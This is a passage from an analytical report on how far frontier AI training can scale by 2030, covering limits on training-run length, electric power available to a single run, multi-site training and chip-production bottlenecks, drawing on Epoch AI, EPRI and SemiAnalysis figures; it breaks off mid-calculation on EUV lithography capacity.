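The 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If Grok 3 took 120 days to train, growth at that rate from Grok 3 would bring runs to 8.6 months in June 2027. If it took 90 days, runs would reach that length in spring 2028.

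The rate of algorithmic progress affects the limit most in this calculation. If algorithms improved 2x a year, the limit would be 12 months, and at 6x a year it would be less than 6 months. For a developer short of power rather than money, the relevant rate is the improvement in computation per watt, about 1.26x a year, instead of the improvement in price-performance. Using that rate only moves the limit to 9 months.

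Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its later estimate because it thinks developers can add chips during a run. But its formula for runs that add chips still gives a shorter limit when budgets grow. With the newer rates for hardware and algorithms, and spending growth of 2.4x a year (a figure EPRI cites for the cost of frontier training), the limit is about 7 months.

None of these limits is sharp, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. With the rates behind the 8.6-month estimate, a run of 6 or 12 months achieves 94% of the maximum, while 3 months achieves 67% and 18 months 70%. A developer that stops at 6 months loses only 6%, so even a small advantage from releasing earlier would justify stopping then.

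### Do developers behave this way?

Developers mostly don't time their training runs around expected progress in hardware and algorithms, at least not deliberately. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the theory on 95 past runs. The average run used a chip that was already two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. New chips appear only every year or two, so most runs were too short for a small delay to bring better hardware. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the researchers that this progress was too unpredictable to plan around.

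The researchers were more than 95% confident that the theory does not describe how developers chose the length of past runs, but they still found its limits plausible. The longest run in their data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months. It is reasonable to hold both views, since a developer can ignore the trade-off and still lose to a competitor that started later. However, the fit between the limits and the data is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any theory that predicted runs of under a year would also have fit.

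An Epoch AI researcher later commented that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

Competition probably shortens runs well before that point. A nine-month run that began just after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 would have ended in February 2025. During that run, Anthropic released Claude 3.5, OpenAI released o1 and DeepSeek released R1. The run's planners could not have known about the reasoning methods that o1 and R1 introduced. Sevilla and colleagues add that committing a cluster for so long is risky because future progress is uncertain, and that developers who rent chips have even more reason to wait and then use many at once.

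The best argument for longer runs is that a developer can change its methods partway through. If it could adopt every new algorithm without starting again, hardware progress would be the only reason to delay a run, and the limit on run length would rise to more than three years. If it could adopt half of the algorithmic progress (measured in logarithms), the limit would be about 14 months.

OpenAI tried this with OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the run took ten months, of which 180 days were spent training. The game and the team's code kept changing, so about every two weeks the researchers modified the partly trained network to fit the new version without losing its skill. They called this surgery and did it more than 20 times. They estimated that restarting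 after every change would have taken 40 months, though they admit the estimate is naive.

After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, the team trained a new system from scratch with the final code and settings. This took two months and about 20% of the original's compute, and the new system won over 98% of its games against the original, which had levelled off at a lower skill level after ten months of training. So surgery let the team continue a long run through many changes, but it did not give the old network the full benefit of the new methods. The comparison somewhat overstates the efficiency of retraining, because the team needed the first run to discover those methods.

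Developers of language models can also give an earlier model more pre-training or reinforcement learning. Compute then accumulates over several releases without delaying a product. The OpenAI Five result suggests that training from scratch eventually becomes the better choice, but it comes from a game-playing network with 159 million parameters, and it is unclear how soon this would happen for a large language model.

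### What happens to compute growth

If training compute grows 5x a year and longer runs supply 1.4x of that, everything else supplies:

5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6x a year

Once runs stop lengthening, compute growth falls to about 3.6x a year unless developers expand their clusters faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an unpublished draft, estimates this rate more directly by calculating how much compute each of 19 frontier models would have used if its hardware had run for exactly one year. It finds growth of 3.2x a year (2.3 to 4.3). If runs stopped lengthening in mid-2027, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use less than a third of the compute that the earlier trend implies.

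Training runs can still get somewhat longer before then. Lengthening them from 90–120 days to 8.6 months would multiply compute by 2.2 to 2.9. Spread over five years, this adds 17–24% a year, slightly more than the 10–20% EPRI assumes in its forecast.

Developers could make up the difference with more computing power, and they seem to have done so once. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, training compute grew about 4.3x a year while the length of the runs barely changed, so the useful speed of the hardware must have grown roughly 4x a year. This comparison uses only two models, and their compute figures are estimates. xAI also achieved the growth partly by giving Grok 3 nearly all of a new 100,000-chip cluster, a gain it can't repeat.

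Recent growth in data centres also favours this response. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. That is faster than the 2.5x a year at which leading clusters grew from 2019 to 2025, but slower than 5x. The sites planned as of June 2026 imply a slowdown to about 2.2x a year, with capacity rising from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. Companies may still announce larger sites for 2028 or enlarge those they have planned.

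A developer can increase training compute faster than single sites allow by spreading a run over several sites or giving it a larger share of the company's chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the largest run could use a larger share. But a rising share can add to growth only temporarily, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth will therefore probably slow, though faster construction could delay the slowdown for a year or two.

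Adding chips also doesn't fully make up for having less time. Early in the Dota 2 system's training, processing eight times as much data per step, which takes about eight times the hardware, made learning only 2.5 times as fast. Berner and colleagues thought the gain might be larger later in training.

Language models face a related problem at larger scales, because chips working on the same run must constantly exchange data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) simulates the best possible arrangement of chips for a three-month run and finds that utilisation starts to fall significantly above about 1e28 FLOP. If training compute grew 4x a year from Grok 4, it would reach that size in autumn 2027, within months of Epoch AI's central date for the limit on duration. Better connections between chips could raise the threshold at most 100-fold. A longer run would also help,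 since it needs fewer chips at once for the same compute.

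## How much electric power a single training run could obtain by 2030

If training runs can't get much longer and chips improve by only about 25% a year, most further growth in compute has to come from more electric power. A developer can get that power at one very large site or by linking several. The largest sites in late 2026 need a little over 1 GW. A single run could probably obtain about 8 GW by 2030, with 3 GW and 20 GW as reasonable low and high estimates.

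### The largest single campuses

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

IT power is the capacity the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. Epoch AI usually estimates a whole facility's power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and by 1.4 for other operators. On that basis, Colossus 2 needs about 1.3 GW and New Carlisle about 1.2 GW. About 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three facilities is uncertain.

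The difference also affects the earlier comparison of efficiency at real sites. The upper bound of 670 W per H100-equivalent for Colossus 2 was based on a capacity of just under 1 GW, which covers only its IT power. The 946 MW estimate gives about 630 W, and including cooling raises that to nearly 900 W. The estimated efficiency improvement over an H100 facility then falls from 22–26% a year to about 14–18%.

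The largest sites with construction under way should roughly double the record by 2028. The last column below applies Epoch AI's usual multipliers.

| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion | Approximate facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 | 2.7 GW |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 2.3 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 | 2.5 GW |
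| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 | 2.0 GW |
| xAI Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 2.1 GW |

Growth from 1,037 MW in November 2026 to 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028 is about 1.7x a year, compared with 2.3x since mid-2024. Some of this slowdown may disappear as companies announce more sites. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and it estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Construction therefore hasn't started on many of the sites that will matter in 2030.

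Epoch AI measures build time from the first visible land clearing to the point where the whole facility reaches 1 GW, so the two years exclude any time a developer spent beforehand finding land and negotiating for electricity. Epoch dates each milestone to the earliest evidence for it in satellite images, permits and company statements.

Two of the biggest sites kept to their recent schedules. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 1 July and Abilene to reach 1 million on 1 November. Colossus 2 had 1.5 million by November. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power implies about 1.15 GW for the whole facility, close to its planned 1.2 GW. But those forecasts covered only a few months, and the record leaves out projects that fail before construction.

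Hyperion will be a harder test. In the June timeline, it has no computing capacity in December 2026 and 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, so Meta would have to bring 1.6 GW of IT power into service in about 13 months. Colossus 2, one of the fastest projects so far, took a little over a year to go from nothing to 946 MW.

Utilities are less likely than builders to deliver on time. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes utilities that agree to supply, for example, 500 MW in 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they can't get the equipment sooner. The utility often pays no penalty, even when the developer has committed billions of dollars.

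In 2024 Epoch AI thought a single campus could have 1–5 GW by 2030 and was unlikely to exceed 10 GW. That still looks about right. Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.7 GW in 2028, would have to grow only 1.36x a year to reach 5 GW in 2030. Much larger sites run into the limits of the grid, because even the highest-capacity power corridors in the US carry only 6–7 GW over long distances, and the largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

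### Joining several sites in one run

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can divide each batch of training data among several sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model and uses its share of the batch to calculate a gradient, the set of corrections to the parameters. The sites then combine their gradients, and each applies the same update before starting on the next batch. This method, called data parallelism, needs only one exchange between sites per batch, but the chips could sit idle if that exchange takes too long.

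Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern half of the US. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect the sites. The cluster would have about 3.7 million Blackwell chips and perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

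The calculation starts with the batch size. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each one:

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds

Epoch AI wants the exchange to take at most 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with computation, the run would take only five days longer.

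Travel time uses little of this allowance. Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the whole ring. Sending the data takes longer, 0.19 seconds, because the gradient for 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each is about 1.2e15 bits and the link carries 6 petabits (6e15 bits) a second. The two delays total about 0.22 seconds.

A 6-petabit link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but it would cost little compared with the data centres it connects. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The data centre buildings would cost about $90 billion and the server racks $150 billion.

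The weakest assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates the 1.1 billion tokens from published research on how large a batch can get before adding more data to it stops helping much. The largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training was 63 million tokens. If batches had to stay that small, the cluster would finish each one in 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange could make the run 80% longer. Faster links would eliminate most of that added time, since the minimum delay on this network is about 25 milliseconds, or 9% of the time per batch.

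Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also found that power would probably limit a distributed training run before communication did. Over an 11,000 km loop, delay would limit a 300-day run to about 6e31 FLOP. Bandwidth (the amount of data the links can carry per second) would limit it to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP, and available power to between 2e28 and 2e30 FLOP. The bandwidth and power ranges overlap, so low bandwidth could still limit a run that obtained an unusually large amount of power.

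In practice, developers have split training over much shorter distances and among fewer sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its Fairwater sites and others in a network across regions. Reinforcement learning should be easier to distribute than pre-training, because sites can generate and grade the model's attempts separately.

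Nobody has publicly shown a frontier training run across dozens of distant sites, and developers have good reasons to avoid one. Any network link between sites can fail, permits differ between states, and some future training method might need more communication than the links allow. Epoch AI expects companies to enlarge single campuses for as long as they can and to spread out mainly above 10 GW.

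Company networks of this kind are very different from volunteer projects that train models over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that these projects are growing about 20x a year but are unlikely to reach frontier-scale compute this decade. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, a hundred-millionth the speed of the links above.

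### How much electricity data centres will use

Forecasts of national and world supply usually give energy per year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so:

average power in GW = TWh per year ÷ 8.76

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW, and expects them to use about 945–950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. That is only 14% growth a year, but the figures include all data centres, most of which don't run AI.

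According to Epoch AI, AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. At an average draw of 70% of capacity, they used about 21 GW, or nearly two-fifths of the average power used by all data centres combined in 2025. AI's share over the whole year must have been lower, since much of that capacity was new.

The International Energy Agency's forecast and the most aggressive projections for AI can't both be close to right. The agency's forecast of 108 GW of consumption corresponds to about 155 GW of capacity for all data centres in the world, if they run at 70% of capacity. Europe 2031's scenario has 370 GW for AI alone by 2031.

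*Powering Intelligence*, a 2026 EPRI study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that data centres will consume 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. The table converts the US forecasts to average power.

| Forecast | Year | TWh | Average GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanford and colleagues, estimate | 2024 | 177–192 | 20–22 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 2028 | 325–580 | 37–66 |
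| Blanford and colleagues, scenarios | 2030 | 380–790 | 43–90 |

The Berkeley figures, which the Belfer Center reports, come from projected shipments of chips and equipment. EPRI instead counts sites in operation, under construction and in planning, then varies the share it assumes companies will complete. Its projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, because construction reached record levels in the 18 months between the two.

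EPRI's scenarios imply 56–132 GW of IT capacity in 2030, compared with 35–44 GW in 2024. These totals include cryptocurrency mining. Blanford and colleagues warn that projects' announced capacity is a poor guide to near-term peak load on the grid, since sites fill up gradually and some generate their own power.

SemiAnalysis forecasts much faster growth than EPRI. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data centre additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. They don't say plainly whether the 84 GW is annual or cumulative, but they also expect the market for on-site power equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029, which makes sense only if the additions are annual. In that case, the US would add more data centre capacity in 2030 alone than EPRI's low scenario has in total. SemiAnalysis tracks the industry building by building, but it forecasts what AI companies will want to build,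 and it sells its models to investors and suppliers who benefit from the boom.

The 2026 forecast is easier to accept because most of those buildings were already under construction when SemiAnalysis made it. Adding 21 GW to 2024's 35–44 GW gives 56–65 GW, without counting anything built in 2025. EPRI's low scenario for 2030 is therefore probably out of date, unless many existing sites close.

### Why new power takes years

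Grid planners need enough generation to cover the year's highest demand with some to spare. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues tracked 40,000 US generators and estimated how much each can be relied on at such times. A gas plant counts for most of its rated capacity. Solar panels count for much less because they all produce at about the same hours, so each new one does less to meet the evening peak. Similarly, once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to get through short emergencies, adding more doesn't help with longer ones.

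The US is adding more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but less than 10 GW of gas in each of 2026 and 2027. Dependable capacity grows by only about 15 GW a year, rising towards 20 GW by the end of the decade. That adds 75–100 GW over five years, part of which new factories and other users need. Yet *The Great Power Up*, a review of the US power market by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025.

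SemiAnalysis calculates that US grids will run out of spare dependable capacity by 2027. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, has already fallen short of its reserve target. Its auction for 2027–28 secured about 134 GW, which leaves a reserve of 14.4%, about 6.5 GW below the 20% target.

Equipment lead times have also grown. In the table, the earlier figures come from Epoch AI's 2024 report and the historical norms in the SemiAnalysis study. The later figures come from SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI's study of distributed training, and S&P Global.

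| Item | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | About 18 months | 3–4 years |
| Transformer for a power plant | About 18 months | 3–4 years |
| Complete gas plant | About 2 years | At least 4 years, and up to 6 for the most efficient type |
| Connecting a large data centre to the grid | – | Over 4.5 years, or 6 and more in key markets |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | About 5 years | – |
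| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years | – |

A utility that orders a gas turbine at the end of 2026 will receive it in late 2029 or 2030, so most of the large gas plants that will supply the grid in 2030 are already on order. A new transmission line that isn't already well advanced won't be finished in time for 2030.

Even approved power plants often don't get built. In PJM's area, projects totalling about 57 GW have completed their grid studies and received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020 developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that had signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, largely because of refused permits, equipment delays or lack of finance. Data centres face regulatory delays too. Texas, one of the main places for new data centres, paused their grid approvals in 2026.

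### Ways round the grid

The quickest alternative is to generate electricity on site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, considers this the most viable route in the near term. Developers can use fuel cells and reciprocating gas engines, which are available sooner than large turbines. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centre capacity from 2028.

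On-site plants used to be expensive because a data centre that must never lose power needs a lot of spare generation. AI companies have relaxed this requirement. Meta designs many of the data centres it builds for itself to be available 99% of the time and leaves out backup generators, which saves about $1 million per megawatt. It has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the grid.

Plans for on-site power have grown quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. By June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, many leading developers were planning sites of more than 5 GW in Texas, though it considered only a few of them credible. A site that size needs its own major gas pipeline, which brings back some of the permitting problems that on-site power was meant to avoid.

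Flexible demand could free capacity on the existing grid. Utilities build for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so many plants stand idle the rest of the time. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for instance, produces only 2% of what it could in a year. Norris and colleagues (2025), whose result Epoch AI cites, found that US grids could supply data centres with another 76 GW if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

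This doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's finding that spare capacity is almost gone, because SemiAnalysis assumes that data centres need full power during peak hours, and Norris and colleagues assume that they don't. A training run that stopped for 22 hours a year would lose about 0.25% of its time, far less than a delay of several years. S&P Global describes an Nvidia system that cut consumption by 25% during grid emergencies without interrupting critical work.

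But utilities must agree to supply a flexible customer, and local power lines may still be too small. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the US Secretary of Energy's advisory board considers flexibility useful but still expects AI to need new gas, solar, wind and batteries. Batteries at the site help with brief cuts in supply, and solar panels save fuel, but a site that relied only on solar and batteries would need a great deal of storage to run through the night.

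### A hard limit or a higher price?

Analysts disagree about whether the US lacks the power for AI or AI companies can buy what they need. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

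The high price of chips relative to power plants is a strong reason to treat power as a cost. An H100 costs about $17,000 per kilowatt of facility power, while a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt. Even if the plant cost three times as much, it would add only 16% to the price of the chips. Epoch AI expected power infrastructure to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, because computation per dollar grows faster than computation per watt. That is a large expense, but affordable for a company that can earn tens of billions of dollars a year from each gigawatt, as SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic.

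Investors can also respond to high prices by funding new power projects. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* reports that 88% of the large US power projects in development are privately organised and funded. The US has added generating capacity quickly before, building a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010.

Money does less to shorten queues, and the CSIS paper puts most weight on "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get electricity. A developer can outbid others for turbines but can't quickly increase how many are made, and it can't pay to skip the permits for a transmission line. On-site power and flexible demand avoid many of these delays, at a price. Electricity seems most likely to be a cost for the industry as a whole by 2030 and a hard limit at particular sites and dates. A single training run is more exposed to that limit than the industry is,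 because it needs all its power at once and in only a few places.

### What share one run could get

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated the power for one run in four steps. It began with 40 GW of US data centre capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. It subtracted 60 GW for other uses, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share would have 33% of this and could devote 80% of its share to one run:

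30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

Varying the assumptions gave a range of 2–45 GW.

The forecast of 30 GW for AI was too low. AI data centres worldwide had reached that capacity by the end of 2025. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers was in the US. If the same share applies to power capacity worldwide, the US had about 22 GW for AI five years before the forecast's date.

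The 33%, though, looks high. The US sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 timeline add up to about 8.8 million H100-equivalents for 1 July, including capacity that was due within weeks. Google had about 21% of this and Meta 17%. Anthropic had between 17% and 30%, depending on how much it gets of the sites it shares with other companies, especially Colossus 2. OpenAI had between 7% and 23%, depending on how it and Microsoft divide their sites. The timeline leaves out many smaller sites, so the true shares are probably lower.

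Other evidence also suggests a share of about a fifth. Dean expected the leading company to have 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, which would be 20–27% of the American total if all the company's compute were in the US. A company may also have much less power available for training than its data centres' total capacity. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that Amazon's cloud business added 3.8 GW in twelve months, compared with 2 GW for Microsoft and about 1 GW for xAI, but Amazon rents much of its capacity to customers.

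The 80% share for one run has the least support. Epoch AI started from a rule of thumb that a developer should spend about as much compute on running a model as on training it. If training compute grows 4x a year, training the next model takes four times as much compute as serving the current one, so training gets 80% of the total. At 2x a year, the same reasoning gives two-thirds.

This leaves out experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. It also assumes that one run gets all the training capacity. xAI gave Grok 3 nearly all of a new cluster, but by mid-2026 it was sharing Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. A developer determined to break the record could still reach 80% for a few months, but half is a more plausible central figure for companies with paying customers.

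### Low, middle and high ceilings for 2030

The remaining input is the total US capacity for AI in 2030. The low case is about 40 GW and assumes that construction nearly stops after 2026. It combines the 22 GW in place at the end of 2025 with most of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to be added in 2026.

The other two cases start from EPRI's scenarios. Uses other than AI accounted for roughly 35 GW of US IT capacity in 2024. If they grow 8% a year, as Epoch AI assumed, they will need 55 GW in 2030. EPRI's high scenario of 132 GW then leaves 77 GW for AI. Multiplying by 1.3 to include cooling gives about 100 GW for whole facilities. The midpoint of EPRI's range, with slower growth in other uses, gives about 65 GW. Because the bottom of the range already looks out of date, the middle case uses a higher figure, 80 GW. The high case assumes EPRI's high scenario and no growth in other uses,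 which gives about 125 GW.

| Ceiling | US capacity for AI | Largest developer's share | Part used for one run | Power for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 GW | 17% | 40% | 3 GW |
| Middle | 80 GW | 20% | 50% | 8 GW |
| High | 125 GW | 25% | 65% | 20 GW |

The middle figure matches Epoch AI's 2024 estimate only because a larger supply offsets a smaller share. Epoch AI's original shares, applied to these supplies, would give about 10, 21 and 33 GW. The result therefore depends about as much on how companies divide their computing capacity as on how much electricity the country can provide.

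Plans for individual sites offer a separate check on these ceilings. The low ceiling is about the planned capacity of Fairwater Wisconsin, which is already under construction, so a developer could reach it with one campus. Stargate, OpenAI's programme of sites with Oracle and SoftBank, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects more than 9 GW by 2029. A run at the middle ceiling would need nearly all of that capacity and would have to span several sites unless one of the giant Texas campuses gets built.

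To reach the high ceiling, the leading developer would need about 31 GW in total, more than three times what Epoch AI projects for Stargate. It would have to link perhaps ten sites the size of New Carlisle or Hyperion, and no developer has yet linked sites at even a tenth of that power. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest run will demand 4–16 GW, which is within these ceilings, though the upper half of that range exceeds the middle ceiling.

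Sites abroad could add to the supply. In Epoch AI's June timeline, Stargate's campus in the United Arab Emirates reaches 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, more than any site had in 2026. But Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A run split between the Gulf and the US would also need fast links much longer than any in the American example.

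## Whether chip production and spending can keep pace

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that the chips, servers and buildings for an AI data centre cost roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, so a developer with 8 GW of power would still need about $400 billion to use it. In a March 2026 interview, he argued that chips will limit AI more than power does by the end of the decade. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. A developer that can't get a grid connection can generate power on site, but it has no comparable way to get around a shortage of chipmaking machines.

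### From wafer to finished chip

Chips start as thin discs of silicon called wafers. A factory uses light to print circuits on each wafer in dozens of layers, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines in volume, and they cost $300–400 million each. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the processor wafers, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins processors and memory into finished AI chips, a step called advanced packaging.

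| Stage | Growth a year | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines in use | About 1.2x to 2030 | Enough for now |
| Leading-edge wafers | 1.05–1.2x (2024 forecast) | Almost no spare capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 1.6x in sales value | Sold out |
| Advanced packaging | About 2x | Oversubscribed |

Packaging has expanded fastest. According to Epoch AI's 2024 report, TSMC expected to package 33,000–35,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and planned to increase capacity by 60% a year. Capacity should reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, almost doubling each year, according to VoxBooster's *AI Chips Statistics 2026*, a round-up that credits the figure to TSMC and the trade paper Digitimes.

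Memory makers have been slower to add capacity. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory because one stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, about 20 times as much as ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge. But each bit takes three to four times as much wafer area as in ordinary memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. They started again only after prices rose, so Patel expects little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028.

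Analysts disagree about which stage of chip production most limits output. The energy data company Enverus names packaging as the main near-term bottleneck (EnergyNow, 2026), while Patel names factory space. The growth rates better support Patel's view and suggest that memory in particular is a bottleneck.

Processor wafers became scarce sooner than forecasters expected. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, so Dean thought wafers wouldn't limit output before 2028. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

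AI chip production grew quickly partly by taking capacity from phones and computers, but less of that capacity is now left to take. Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Consumer devices still use more than half of all memory, so some capacity could still shift to AI. Patel expects high memory prices to cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 500–600 million in 2027, which would free more memory capacity for AI.

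### Measured output since 2023

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, it starts from reported revenue and estimates average prices, as its *AI Chip Sales Documentation* explains. For Google, it uses press reports and comments by Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips. The data also cover Amazon and Huawei.

Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It grew about 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for the new H100. An earlier Epoch AI fit, reported in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gave 3.3x a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), but it used data from 2022 onward, which included that rush.

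Growth may have slowed further during the period since 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the evidence isn't statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. A single quarter can also change the apparent trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Dean estimated that the whole world produced that much in 2023.

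By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12–16 million of them were in operation, because chips take one or two quarters to install.

### The AI 2027 forecast and what happened

Dean's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is a useful test because it separates the causes of growth. It begins with computing power per unit of chip area, which Dean expects to grow 1.35x a year. Next comes the total area of AI chips produced. Dean assumes that packaging and memory capacity both double every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives about 1.65x. Multiplying the two gives the growth of the world's stock:

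1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25x a year

With its share of that stock also growing 1.5x a year, the leading company's compute grows 3.4x.

| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Output, H100-equivalents | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
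| World stock, H100-equivalents | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Total cost per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |

The 2023 and 2024 columns are estimates of the past. For 2025 and 2026, later data allow a comparison, with OpenAI as the leading company:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
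| World stock, end of 2025 | 18M | 20M sold, 12–16M operating |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1x | About 3x |
| Leading company's average compute, 2025 | 1M | About 1M |
| Its spending on compute, 2025 | $16B | About $16B |
| Its spending on compute, 2026 | $40B | $50B planned |
| Power capacity of AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |

Dean's forecast was close on the number of chips but too low on their growth, because it started from a larger stock than Epoch AI now estimates for 2024. If the stock grows 2.6x in 2026, the rate Epoch AI measured for the year to autumn, it will reach about 52 million, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. Dean also correctly forecast a rising share. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x in 2025 while the world's grew about 3x, so its share of the world's compute grew 1.5x.

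Dean's forecast was least accurate on power. The world's AI data centres had about 1,500 W of capacity for each H100-equivalent sold, but Dean had expected little more than half that.

Training runs also seem to have fallen behind Dean's forecast, which expected a run of 1e27 FLOP to finish by May 2025 and one of 4e27 FLOP by February 2026. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, and a shortage of chips can't explain the gap.

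### When lithography becomes the limit

Patel's case for a later slowdown starts from the number of times a wafer must pass through an EUV machine. One gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 advanced processor wafers, and each goes through 20 EUV passes, or 1.1 million in all. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

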